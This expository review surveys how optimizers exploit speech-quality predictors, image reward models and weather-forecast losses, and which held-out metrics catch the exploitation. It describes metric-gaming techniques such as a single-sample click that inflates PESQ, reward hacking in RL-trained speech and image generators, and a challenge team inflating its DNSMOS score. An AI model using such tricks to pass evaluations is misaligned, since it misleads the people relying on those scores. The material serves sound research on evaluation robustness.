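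The high STOI scores are weaker evidence that the outputs sound good, because STOI also uses magnitudes and would miss phase damage, which can be audible. Hayes and colleagues describe speech and music synthesizers in which a waveform loss, or training against a network trained to detect synthetic sound, reduced artefacts left by magnitude losses.

A developer can check for a simple delay by shifting the output to the position where it correlates best with the reference and then recalculating SI-SDR. This won't correct delays that differ between frequencies. SDR can discount some of those delays, but it also discounts too many other errors. Le Roux and colleagues designed a filter that removed most of the spectrum of a speech recording, and the result had an SDR of 11.6 dB but an SI-SDR of −4.7 dB.

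### Squared error favours blurred forecasts

In weather forecasting, a conflict between pointwise and spectral error does show what developers optimized. A forecast that puts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place has two errors, one where the storm should be and one where the forecast puts it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm has only the first error, just as silence had a lower squared error than the delayed tone.

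Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the consequence for training. Suppose the true value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1, while one with half the amplitude has an error of 0.75 and only a quarter of the true variance. Halving the noisy recording improved its signal-to-noise ratio for the same reason.

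The result also holds separately at each spatial scale, where the correlation is called coherence. Large weather systems are fairly predictable several days ahead but small ones are not, so a model trained on squared error keeps the large ones and flattens the small ones.

Subich and colleagues measured this in GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather on a grid with about 28 km spacing. Its five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and a larger share at shorter wavelengths. Its five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in 2022 put the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it far too weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the bias towards weak storms grew with forecast length.

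During training of a coarser version of GraphCast, forecast amplitude at wavelengths of about 400 km dropped early and then partly recovered as the model learned to predict that scale. The spectral deficit was therefore largest near the start and shrank as the forecasts improved, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from a warning of future decline.

To remove the incentive to blur, they changed the loss. With P for the forecast's energy at a given scale, Q for the true energy and C for the coherence, the ordinary squared error is a sum over scales of

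(√P − √Q)² + 2√(PQ)(1 − C).

A model can shrink the second term by lowering P, without predicting anything more accurately. The adjusted loss, AMSE, replaces √(PQ) with the larger of P and Q, so lowering P below Q no longer shrinks that term.

Subich and colleagues then fine-tuned GraphCast with several losses. The scores below are for five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. They measure how well a group of forecasts with different starting times matches the outcome, and lower is better.

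| Fine-tuning loss | Fine scales in long forecasts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | strongly smoothed | 84.3 |
| Squared error | strongly smoothed | 82.1 |
| Absolute error | smoothed, less so at medium scales | 80.6 |
| AMSE, forecasts up to three days | realistic down to about 160 km | 80.5 |
| AMSE, six-hour forecasts only | realistic down to about 450 km, then too much energy | 94.7 |

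The full AMSE training also brought cyclone intensities up to the quality of the reference data, while errors in storm position stayed the same. Training with AMSE on only six-hour forecasts restored fine-scale energy too, but much of it was noise and the score got worse, so a realistic spectrum doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

Later work shows that the blurring isn't specific to GraphCast. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that every design trained on squared error lost fine-scale energy. The models also made many of the same errors. The shared part grew from about 50% of the error variance on day 1 to about 60% on day 5. Disagreement between the models would therefore be a poor way to detect blurring, but comparing any one model's spectrum with the observed spectrum reveals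 it.

Forecasts can be sharper without losing much accuracy. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) report that the AMSE loss alone may slightly worsen their model's pointwise error. Combining it with a term for differences between neighbouring locations kept that error very close to that of the model trained on squared error and gave much better spectra. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) instead adds constraints in a learned, compressed representation of the atmosphere. Its model lost only 3.6% of its wind energy on average.

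### The perception-distortion trade-off

Some of this conflict would remain in an ideal system with unlimited training data. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove this for image restoration, where a system estimates an original image X from a degraded version Y. They separate two qualities:

- Distortion is the average difference between the estimate X̂ and the original, E[Δ(X, X̂)].
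- Perceptual quality depends on the distance d between the distribution of the system's outputs and that of real images. It is perfect when even an ideal observer could only guess whether an image is real.

The perception-distortion function P(D) is the smallest distance d that any system can reach while keeping its distortion at or below D. Under the theorem, P(D) never rises as D increases, and its curve is convex for most common choices of d. A system on this curve can reduce distortion only by giving up some realism, and vice versa. When the curve is convex, this tradeoff is most severe at the ends, so the last small reductions in distortion require the largest sacrifices in realism.

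The first part follows almost directly from the definition, since a looser limit on distortion only adds systems to choose from. The theorem matters because, by a further result, minimizing distortion generally fails to reproduce the distribution of real images when the degradation has destroyed information. Many originals could have produced the same blurry photograph, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, which is usually not a realistic image. Picking the most probable original avoids averaging but has its own bias. In an experiment with noisy images, some of handwritten digits and some blank, this rule returned blanks more often as the noise increased. Blau and Michaeli prove that no distortion measure reliably avoids the problem. A measure that preserves the distribution in one setting can stop doing so after an arbitrarily small change in the data.

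A system can always reach perfect perceptual quality with at most twice the lowest possible squared error, a difference of 3 dB. It does this by drawing one plausible original at random instead of averaging them all. The drawn image and the true one vary independently around the same average, so their squared difference is on average twice the variance, which is the lowest possible error. In the simple forecasting model, restoring full variability multiplies the error by only 2/(1 + ρ), which is 1.33 for ρ = 0.5 and approaches 2 only as the outcome becomes unpredictable.

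Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 systems that enlarge images fourfold, using six distortion measures and a separate measure of realism. No system combined very low distortion, by any of the six measures, with very high realism. Systems far from that combination could improve on both distortion and realism at once, but among systems close to it, those with lower distortion were less realistic. Two metrics can therefore agree early in a system's development and later conflict because the system has become good enough to approach the limit.

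The trade-off also applies to spectral losses that compare each output with its own reference, since these are distortion measures too. Comparing average spectra, as meteorologists do, is closer to a test of realism, but it is incomplete because noise can have the right spectrum. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers the extension to compression, where the number of available bits is a third quantity in the trade-off.

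### Separating the cases

Comparing such a conflict with its level before optimization removes constant differences, such as a delay in the recording equipment. It doesn't separate harmless delays from blurring, because both can appear during training. When Kolbæk and colleagues gave the magnitude-trained network speech 20 dB louder than the noise, SI-SDR fell from 18.96 dB for the input to −1.68 dB for the output, but STOI stayed at 0.98, so an alarm based on that change alone would have been false.

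It is more informative to compare systems that have the same data and design but different training losses. The speech enhancers had low SI-SDR under four different losses, all of which largely ignore phase. Under one of these losses, the size of the conflict between metrics also changed unpredictably with the learning rate. This pattern suggests that the conflict comes from something the losses don't constrain, rather than from exploitation of any one loss.

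In the weather models, by contrast, the evidence identifies squared error as the cause of the low fine-scale energy. The energy was consistently too low in models trained on squared error, and coherence predicted the size of the deficit. In GraphCast, it stayed low after further training on squared error but recovered under AMSE.

The blur is not evidence that the forecasts were getting worse overall. Further training on squared error improved GraphCast's five-day score from 84.3 to 82.1 (lower is better) without removing the blur. The blur did harm forecasts of storm strength, so whether it matters depends on what people use the forecasts for.

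Training on other losses can also show whether a conflict was avoidable. In Blau and Michaeli's digit experiment, a network trained for both accuracy and realism matched the distortion of the most-probable-image rule and produced far more realistic images, so that rule was not at the limit of the tradeoff. If no alternative improves one measure without worsening the other, the conflict may be unavoidable, and the choice depends on the application, such as medical imaging, which may need accuracy more than realism. But a single alternative run may be misleading, since changing only the learning rate moved SI-SDR by up to 12 dB in the magnitude-trained enhancers.

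## Experiments that optimize speech-quality metrics directly

When speech metrics disagree, researchers can check them by playing the recordings to people. Several groups have raised a speech-quality score, either by training a system on it or by altering recordings sample by sample, and then compared the results with other metrics. In the most informative experiments, listeners also judged whether the speech sounded better.

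### Listening tests and the metrics that predict them

Listening tests come closest to measuring target quality directly, and Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021), in *DNSMOS P.835*, call them the "gold standard". Listeners usually rate each recording from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score (MOS). In a MUSHRA test, they compare several versions of one recording and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is the clean original, unlabelled, which helps identify careless listeners.

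PESQ, a standard from 2001, predicts the MOS by comparing a processed recording with the clean original. It matches the two in volume and timing, applies a model of human hearing, adds up the remaining differences and converts the total to the MOS scale. The International Telecommunication Union has withdrawn PESQ in favour of POLQA, but PESQ is still the usual quality metric in research on removing noise from speech.

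Newer predictors are neural networks trained on listeners' ratings, and they don't need a clean original recording. DNSMOS scores the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. NISQA, which Mittag, Naderi and colleagues (2021) designed for distortions in communication networks, also predicts four specific qualities, such as noisiness and loudness. UTMOS was trained on ratings of synthetic speech from 187 systems, and its ranking of systems correlated with listeners' ranking at above 0.9. These correlations were measured on recordings that nobody had optimized for the predictor, but developers now also use the predictors as training rewards.

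### Training a network on PESQ

De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained one network design to remove noise from speech with different losses. One version minimized squared error on the waveform, and another maximized a differentiable copy of PESQ. The table includes ESTOI, which estimates intelligibility, and the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong:

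| Measure | Noisy input | Trained on squared error | Trained on PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS, overall | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| ESTOI | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Word errors | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The PESQ-trained network reached a PESQ of 3.82, which would have been state of the art on this benchmark. But when ten audio experts rated a sample of the recordings, they gave that network the lowest ratings, below even the noisy input. The network had added high-pitched artefacts.

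The fall in SI-SDR is not conclusive on its own, because an inaudible delay can lower it almost as far. The fall in DNSMOS is stronger evidence, because DNSMOS doesn't compare the output with a reference, so a delay can't explain it. ESTOI rose and the word errors barely changed, probably because the artefacts left the words intelligible. A developer who relied on those two measures would have missed the problem.

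To expose more loopholes, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version to raise PESQ while lowering SI-SDR. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then added the click without a network, by replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with 666 and leaving the noise untouched. PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

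The click works because PESQ measures a recording's volume by adding up its squared samples. One enormous sample dominates that sum, so the volume matching fails and PESQ severely underestimates the differences between the recordings. The comparison misses the click itself because PESQ multiplies each short frame by a window that is zero at its first sample. Estimating the volume from the 85th percentile of the squared samples made the differentiable copy essentially immune to the click, and its scores on ordinary recordings still correlated with PESQ's at 0.973. This change does not remove the separate weakness behind the high-pitched artefacts.

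In a further experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues optimized six noisy recordings directly for 25,000 iterations, adjusting every audio sample except the first and last few hundred, which they kept fixed to rule out the click. The score from the differentiable copy of PESQ rose from 1.89 to 4.40 and official PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and DNSMOS from 2.63 to 2.08.

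They recorded PESQ and SI-SDR at every iteration. SI-SDR fell sharply for all six recordings, from an average of 8.5 dB to 0.5 dB. Official PESQ improved for most of the run, then fell for some recordings while the copy's score was still improving. Official PESQ was a held-out metric, but it shared most of the copy's errors, so its late fall was a poor warning. An informal listen at the end revealed distortion and noise louder than in the original recordings. Nobody rated the intermediate versions, so the run doesn't show whether SI-SDR fell before the speech began to sound worse.

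### Attacks on learned predictors

A predictor's score can also change when quality does not. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) altered recordings to push DNSMOS towards a chosen score, keeping the peak of the added signal at least 30 dB below that of the speech. One recording's scores for speech, background and overall quality fell from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1 each. Thirty-five people compared 30 pairs of recordings, 21 of which included an altered version. At most ten people reported a difference in any pair. This happened for two pairs, one of which contained identical recordings.

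Huang and Toda (2026) did the reverse in *Attacking UTMOS*. They degraded clean speech as much as possible while keeping its UTMOS score steady. PESQ fell sharply, but UTMOS stayed close to its original value. Random noise lowered both scores, so UTMOS did respond to ordinary damage, and the optimizer had to find distortions that barely affected its score.

Huang and Toda judged these recordings by ear themselves and reserved the formal listening test for a different attack, which tried to lower UTMOS while preserving quality. In one condition, UTMOS fell from 4.30 to 2.01, while PESQ fell only from 4.50 to 3.41 and the listeners' average rating from 4.46 to 3.50. Across all eight conditions, PESQ correlated at 0.96 with the ratings of 14 listeners. PESQ was therefore a good held-out check on UTMOS, even though it had failed badly as a training target.

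The timing of the disagreement depended on how the optimizer could change the speech. When it altered the waveform directly, its first step filled the recording with white noise, and PESQ and UTMOS both fell sharply. Further steps adjusted the noise until UTMOS recovered, so the metrics disagreed only after the speech was damaged. When the optimizer instead worked through a neural network that generates speech, PESQ fell gradually while UTMOS held steady, and the gap grew along with the damage. These traces come from one recording and an attack designed to cause damage, so ordinary training may behave differently, but they show that disagreement does not always come before damage.

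### Raising four predictors at once

Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, ran the sharpest test of whether agreement among several predictors is evidence of better speech. They took the outputs of seven noise-removal systems from the URGENT 2026 challenge, a competition in which entrants restore degraded speech. Without changing the systems, they added a small signal to each output and adjusted it over 500 steps to minimize

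(1 − λ) · D − λ · (average predicted score).

Here D measures how much the altered recording differs from the system's output in waveform and spectral magnitudes. A larger λ gives more weight to raising the scores. The optimization used four predictors, DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ, all of which counted towards the challenge ranking. It did not use a fifth, Distill-MOS.

The table shows how scores changed for the challenge's baseline system at λ = 0.05:

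| Measure | Optimizing DNSMOS alone | Optimizing all four predictors |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | +0.88 | +0.75 |
| NISQA | −0.11 | +2.06 |
| UTMOS | −0.02 | +0.47 |
| SCOREQ | −0.17 | +0.35 |
| Distill-MOS (held out) | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| PESQ (held out) | −0.12 | −0.07 |

When only DNSMOS was the target, the other predictors fell, which would have been a useful warning, but optimizing all four removed it. The same happened with the other six systems, where all four predictors rose but Distill-MOS changed by at most 0.03. At the weaker setting, λ = 0.005, the eight reference-based measures changed by at most 0.01, except for a measure of transcription accuracy, which rose in some cases and fell in others.

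This can happen even if the four predictors share no error. The optimizer could have combined several small alterations, each exploiting a different predictor. The flat Distill-MOS score fits this explanation, since an error common to all four would probably have raised the score of this fifth predictor too. Agreement among predictors is therefore weak evidence once the optimizer has access to all of them.

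The spread of scores widened because NISQA was much easier to raise than the other metrics. For the baseline system, the standard deviation among the four average scores grew from 0.32 to 0.86. The earlier result that selecting on a panel's mean leaves its spread unchanged does not apply here, because it assumed interchangeable metrics. A developer watching the spread might have become suspicious, but a real improvement could also widen it if NISQA responds more strongly to quality than the other metrics do.

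Eleven listeners then rated ten recordings in a MUSHRA test. It covered two systems, called baird and RICK2000, which had come first and last among the finalists in the challenge's own listening test:

| Comparison | Difference in rating | 95% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICK2000 minus baird, both unaltered | +8.48 | +2.5 to +14.5 | 13.4 |
| baird, altered at λ = 0.005 | −0.22 | −2.2 to +1.7 | 1.8 |
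| baird, altered at λ = 0.05 | −1.20 | −5.0 to +2.6 | 4.3 |
| RICK2000, altered at λ = 0.005 | −0.65 | −2.6 to +1.3 | 2.2 |

Finding no significant difference would not by itself show that quality had stayed the same, because a small test can miss a real effect. Ochiai and colleagues therefore calculated an equivalence bound, the smallest margin within which they could conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the true difference lay. For baird at the weaker setting, the bound was 1.8 points in either direction on the 100-point scale. Even the largest bound for an altered recording, 4.3 points, is about half the difference between the two real systems. Yet the stronger setting had raised baird's NISQA score by 1.99 points.

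The scores therefore overstated quality, but quality did not detectably fall. An alarm based on the gap to Distill-MOS would have correctly flagged the overstatement but given a false warning of decline. A small decline is still possible, since all three estimates were negative and PESQ fell by 0.05 to 0.17 at the stronger setting. The test also used few recordings, all in English. Its listeners preferred RICK2000 to baird, the opposite of the challenge's result, so the results of listening tests can also depend on the recordings and the method.

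The altered scores would have changed the challenge ranking. URGENT 2026 averages ranks from four groups of metrics, and only the top six systems advance to a listening test. With the stronger alteration, the baseline would have risen from 13th to 6th and displaced a finalist, although its noise removal was no better. With the weaker one, RICK2000 would have risen from 6th to 3rd. Optimizing DNSMOS alone would not have helped the baseline, and at the stronger setting it would have dropped the baseline to 15th.

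Other competitions are more exposed to metric optimization because they base the final ranking on computed metrics. Ochiai and colleagues describe a team in one of them, REAL-TSE, that altered its entry and raised its DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18 while the task's other metrics stayed the same. The team did not run a listening test. Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organizers keep the predictors used for ranking secret and leave final decisions to listeners.

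### How easily an optimizer can exploit each predictor

NISQA's large gains suggest that an optimizer can raise some predictors' scores more than others. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, compared four predictors under the same attack. The attacker was a small network trained using only a predictor's scores, without access to its internal workings. It altered each recording's representation inside a neural codec, a network that compresses audio and then reconstructs it.

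They counted a hack when the altered recording scored more than 0.3 points above an unaltered reconstruction and at least one independent measure, such as SI-SDR or ESTOI, got worse by a set margin. They trained five attackers against each predictor:

| Predictor | Average hack rate | Highest of five attackers | Average score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | 91.6% | +0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | 25.2% | +0.19 |
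| DNSMOS | 13.6% | 20.0% | +0.12 |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | 7.6% | +0.14 |

The comparison with an unaltered reconstruction matters because the codec alone can change a score. The average shift ranged from −0.10 for SSL-MOS to +0.14 for NISQA. Comparing with the original recording instead would have put the hack rate at 18.3% for DNSMOS and 83.9% for NISQA. The largest correction was for a version of SSL-MOS that Alavi and Williamson had retrained to resist attacks. Its scores for unaltered reconstructions were 0.95 points higher than for the originals, so its hack rate was 31% before the correction and 8% after.

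Five attackers that differed only in their random seed also varied in their success against one fixed predictor, from 0% to 38%. A developer who tried only one of them could easily have concluded that the predictor was safe. The differences between NISQA and UTMOS are more reliable, because even the least successful attacker on NISQA reached 87.6%.

A metric with a low hack rate under this attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. UTMOS had the lowest rate here, but Huang and Toda used its gradients to find badly damaged speech that kept a high score. The rates also can't show how often disagreement would miss an exploit, because the definition of a hack already requires another measure to get worse. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test. UTMOS and DNSMOS barely changed on the recordings counted as hacks of SSL-MOS, which suggests that much of the damage was slight.

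A stronger attack on SSL-MOS, which used the predictor's gradients to alter the waveform, also raised UTMOS, by 0.80. Both predictors were trained on the same collection of rated synthetic speech, so shared errors plausibly caused the increase. If so, UTMOS would have been a misleading check on SSL-MOS.

### An exploit that two held-out predictors favoured

Alavi and Williamson also used SSL-MOS as the reward for training a small noise-removal network. They left out the usual KL penalty, so only the reward limited what the network could exploit. Averaged over three training runs, the scores changed as follows relative to the network before this training:

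| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| SSL-MOS (the reward) | +0.263 |
| NISQA | +0.335 |
| UTMOS | +0.018 |
| DNSMOS | −0.075 |
| PESQ | −0.226 |
| ESTOI | −0.057 |
| SI-SDR | −6.1 dB |

NISQA rose by more than the reward did, so a developer who used it as the only held-out metric would have seen the whole gain confirmed. A majority vote among the three held-out predictors would also have favoured the new network. Word errors and speaker similarity barely changed.

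The other measures moved in the direction expected of an exploit, but they are hard to interpret without listeners. Alavi and Williamson repeated the training with versions of SSL-MOS that they had retrained to resist attacks. The reward rose at least as much as it had with the original SSL-MOS, and DNSMOS and SI-SDR fell about as far, but PESQ changed by only −0.034 and +0.019 with the two main versions. Of these three measures, only PESQ distinguished the original reward from the apparently safer ones, although its fall under the original reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

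One of the retrained predictors was a good check on the network trained on the original SSL-MOS, which it scored at 2.77, down from 3.72 before that training. It was a poor check on the network trained on its own score, which it rated 3.99. Alavi and Williamson acknowledge that the retrained predictor may simply give lower scores to any degraded audio. Retraining also made it less accurate on unfamiliar recordings, where its average rank correlation with listeners fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

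### Rewards that combine several metrics

Developers often try to prevent exploitation by rewarding several metrics together. In *FLOWSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) first trained a noise-removal model on one metric at a time. When they rewarded only DNSMOS, the DNSMOS score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 steps, an increase they considered implausible. DNSMOS fell when they rewarded only the similarity of the speaker's voice, or only SpeechBERTScore, which compares content with the clean recording. The fall could come from exploitation, but it could also occur because the metrics measure different aspects of speech.

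A weighted combination then raised all three metrics. DNSMOS rose from 3.373 to 3.549, about four-fifths of the gain that had seemed implausible. Wang and colleagues interpret the joint rise as a sign of less reward hacking. But the reward included every metric in that evaluation, and they report no listening test. Given the results of Ochiai and colleagues, a joint rise in rewarded metrics is not enough to show that the speech improved.

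Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, did ask listeners. They trained a model that generates clean speech as a sequence of audio tokens, using a reward equal to

DNSMOS + UTMOS + (1 − word error rate).

They also trained versions on each component of the reward alone, and 21 people compared the outputs in pairs. Listeners preferred the version trained on the combined reward to the model without this training in 71% of comparisons. The UTMOS-only version was roughly level with that model, but listeners preferred the DNSMOS-only version to it in about a third of comparisons, so training on DNSMOS alone appears to have made the speech worse.

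Each person judged ten samples, which gives only about 21 votes for each of the ten pairings, so a 71% preference is compatible with a true preference anywhere from 50% to almost 90%. The version trained only on word errors ranked second overall but lost to the untrained model in 60% of their direct comparisons, which also suggests noise. The model's large gains on a personalized variant of DNSMOS add little independent evidence, because the variant may share errors with the DNSMOS used in the reward.

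If the preference is real, at least two differences could explain why this combination worked better than the one Ochiai and colleagues tested. First, this combination checked whether a speech recognizer could recover the right words. Second, the optimization could change only which audio tokens the model chose, whereas Ochiai and colleagues could adjust every sample of the waveform. Neither experiment varied these factors separately.

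In text-to-speech, an exploit can improve the rewarded quality and harm another. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Mandarin speech generator to increase an emotion-recognition model's score. Twenty listeners rated its emotional expression at 3.65, up from 3.52 for an ordinary fine-tuned version, but its naturalness fell from 3.72 to 3.61, a drop small enough to be chance. The generator had learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the model's score. Training on a more robust emotion model raised the listeners' ratings to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness, so the two qualities did not have to conflict.

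According to Alavi and Williamson, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in text-to-speech when optimizing for predicted quality. The predicted-quality score rose while scores on an independent panel of metrics fell.

### Which held-out measures gave a warning

The held-out measures responded differently depending on what the optimizer had exploited:

| Optimized score | Fell or stayed flat | Rose | Listeners |
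|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ (de Oliveira and colleagues) | POLQA, DNSMOS, SI-SDR | ESTOI | rated it below the noisy input |
| DNSMOS alone (Ochiai and colleagues) | NISQA, UTMOS, SCOREQ, Distill-MOS, PESQ | none of these | no test |
| Four predictors together (Ochiai and colleagues) | Distill-MOS, PESQ | none of these | heard no improvement |
| SSL-MOS (Alavi and Williamson) | PESQ, ESTOI, SI-SDR, DNSMOS | NISQA, UTMOS | no test |

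PESQ and POLQA have the best record when they are not part of the objective. Their advantage over learned predictors is that they compare the output with the clean original. But real-world recordings usually have no clean original, and neither does text-to-speech output when nobody has recorded the sentence, so developers in those settings have to rely on learned predictors or listeners.

No learned predictor was a dependable check in every case. DNSMOS fell when PESQ was the target, but it did not distinguish the original SSL-MOS reward from the safer ones. NISQA fell slightly when DNSMOS was the target and rose when SSL-MOS was. Distill-MOS correctly stayed flat in the one experiment that compared it with listeners, but that experiment did not test it against an optimizer targeting a closely related predictor.

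These experiments also provide little evidence about lead time. The listening tests used finished recordings or fully trained models, so they can't show when quality began to fall or whether a held-out metric changed first. An experiment could test this by saving outputs at regular intervals during optimization, then having listeners rate them and scoring them with the same metrics.

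## Metric conflicts in image generation and machine translation

Speech researchers can settle a conflict between metrics with a listening test. Image generation researchers rely more on visual inspection or an AI judge, but they track more metrics during training. Translation researchers have human ratings for some of the clearest conflicts.

### Rewards for text-to-image models

To fine-tune a text-to-image model with reinforcement learning, developers use a reward model to score several images generated from each prompt.

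Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards:

- HPS, a score from a network fine-tuned on people's preferences between images
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt
- HPS and the detector together
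- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt

Of the eight metrics tracked, HPS, PickScore, Aesthetic Score and DeQA mainly measure appearance. The detector, ORM and VQAScore measure how well the image matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

Most gains were in metrics from the same family as the reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for showing the right objects. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward, so even metrics from the same family as the reward did not always improve.

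These conflicts could reflect a tradeoff between beauty and accuracy, but the images also had structural artifacts under all four rewards, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Optimizing for HPS produced garish colours, and optimizing for the detector produced simple scenes centred on a few objects.

Hong and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a general multimodal model, as an outside judge to rate images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. For the 1-billion-parameter model, training on each reward raised the overall rating, from 0.28 to between 0.33 and 0.38, and also raised realism. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on HPS lowered the overall rating from 0.47 to 0.45 and realism from 0.55 to 0.47. The tracked metrics had diverged in much the same way at both sizes, so their divergence did not predict whether GPT-4o's ratings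 would rise or fall.

### A panel that misses damaged images

To find out why the artifacts survived, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had a visible artifact. The table shows how often each existing reward scored the clean image higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half a success, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
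|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

The average accuracy is only 0.54. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, scored the damaged image higher more often than chance would easily explain. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, probably because a person with a duplicated limb is still recognizable as a person.

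A panel of these rewards would therefore be poor at detecting artifacts. Neither the held-out gap nor the panel spread can reveal a shared error, such as a defect that lowers quality but leaves every score unchanged. The rewards may still disagree about a damaged image, but much of that disagreement would come from other properties, such as colour. Averaging would not help, because rewards that score two images equally do not affect the choice between them, and the others are often wrong.

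Hong and colleagues then built a detector for this defect by asking an open vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question. The resulting score, ArtifactReward, had an accuracy of 0.80 on the pairs. It did not rise meaningfully during training on any of the existing rewards. This suggests that training failed to remove artifacts, but a falling score would be stronger evidence of harm.

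Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings in every configuration, at both model sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS, the rating rose from 0.47 to 0.66.

### A reward that keeps rising after images collapse

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used HPSv2, a version of the HPS score, as the reward for training FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. The score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. When they trained on UnifiedReward instead, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style.

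The trained models were also compared with the original on several other measures, including the benchmarks UniGenBench, GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which test whether images follow detailed prompts.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.14 (the reward) |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
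| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 58.77 | 63.62 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 | 67.28 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 | 50.20 |

Under HPSv2, all four held-out quality scores rose, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the gain was real. Scores on the three benchmarks fell, which would have signaled a problem. Under UnifiedReward, all six held-out measures rose even though the images were turning dark. If the darkness made the images worse overall, none of the six measures showed the decline. The evidence that the images got worse comes from visual inspection, and the model's better prompt-following may have been a real improvement alongside the damage.

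The table compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks began to fall before step 160.

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the way the training algorithm rescales rewards. For each image in a group, it calculates

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

When a reward model gives similar images almost identical scores, the group's standard deviation, which is the denominator in the normalization, is tiny. A difference of 0.001 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.001 has the same influence as a difference of 0.1 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1, so training can amplify noise and small biases in the score.

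Their alternative compares every pair of images in a group and rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins. The drift towards dark images was much weaker, even when they used the same UnifiedReward scores to decide the comparisons. How easily an optimizer exploits a metric therefore depends on the training method as well as the metric.

### What the Fréchet Inception Distance measures

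The rewards above score one image at a time. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), long the standard metric for image generators, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. If μᵣ and Σᵣ are the average and covariance of the real images' features, and μ_g and Σ_g are those of the generated images, then

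FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. A generator could therefore reach a distance of zero by matching the average and spread of that feature, whatever else was wrong with its images. With 2,048 features the constraint is much tighter, but defects that leave the features' averages and covariances unchanged still don't affect the score.

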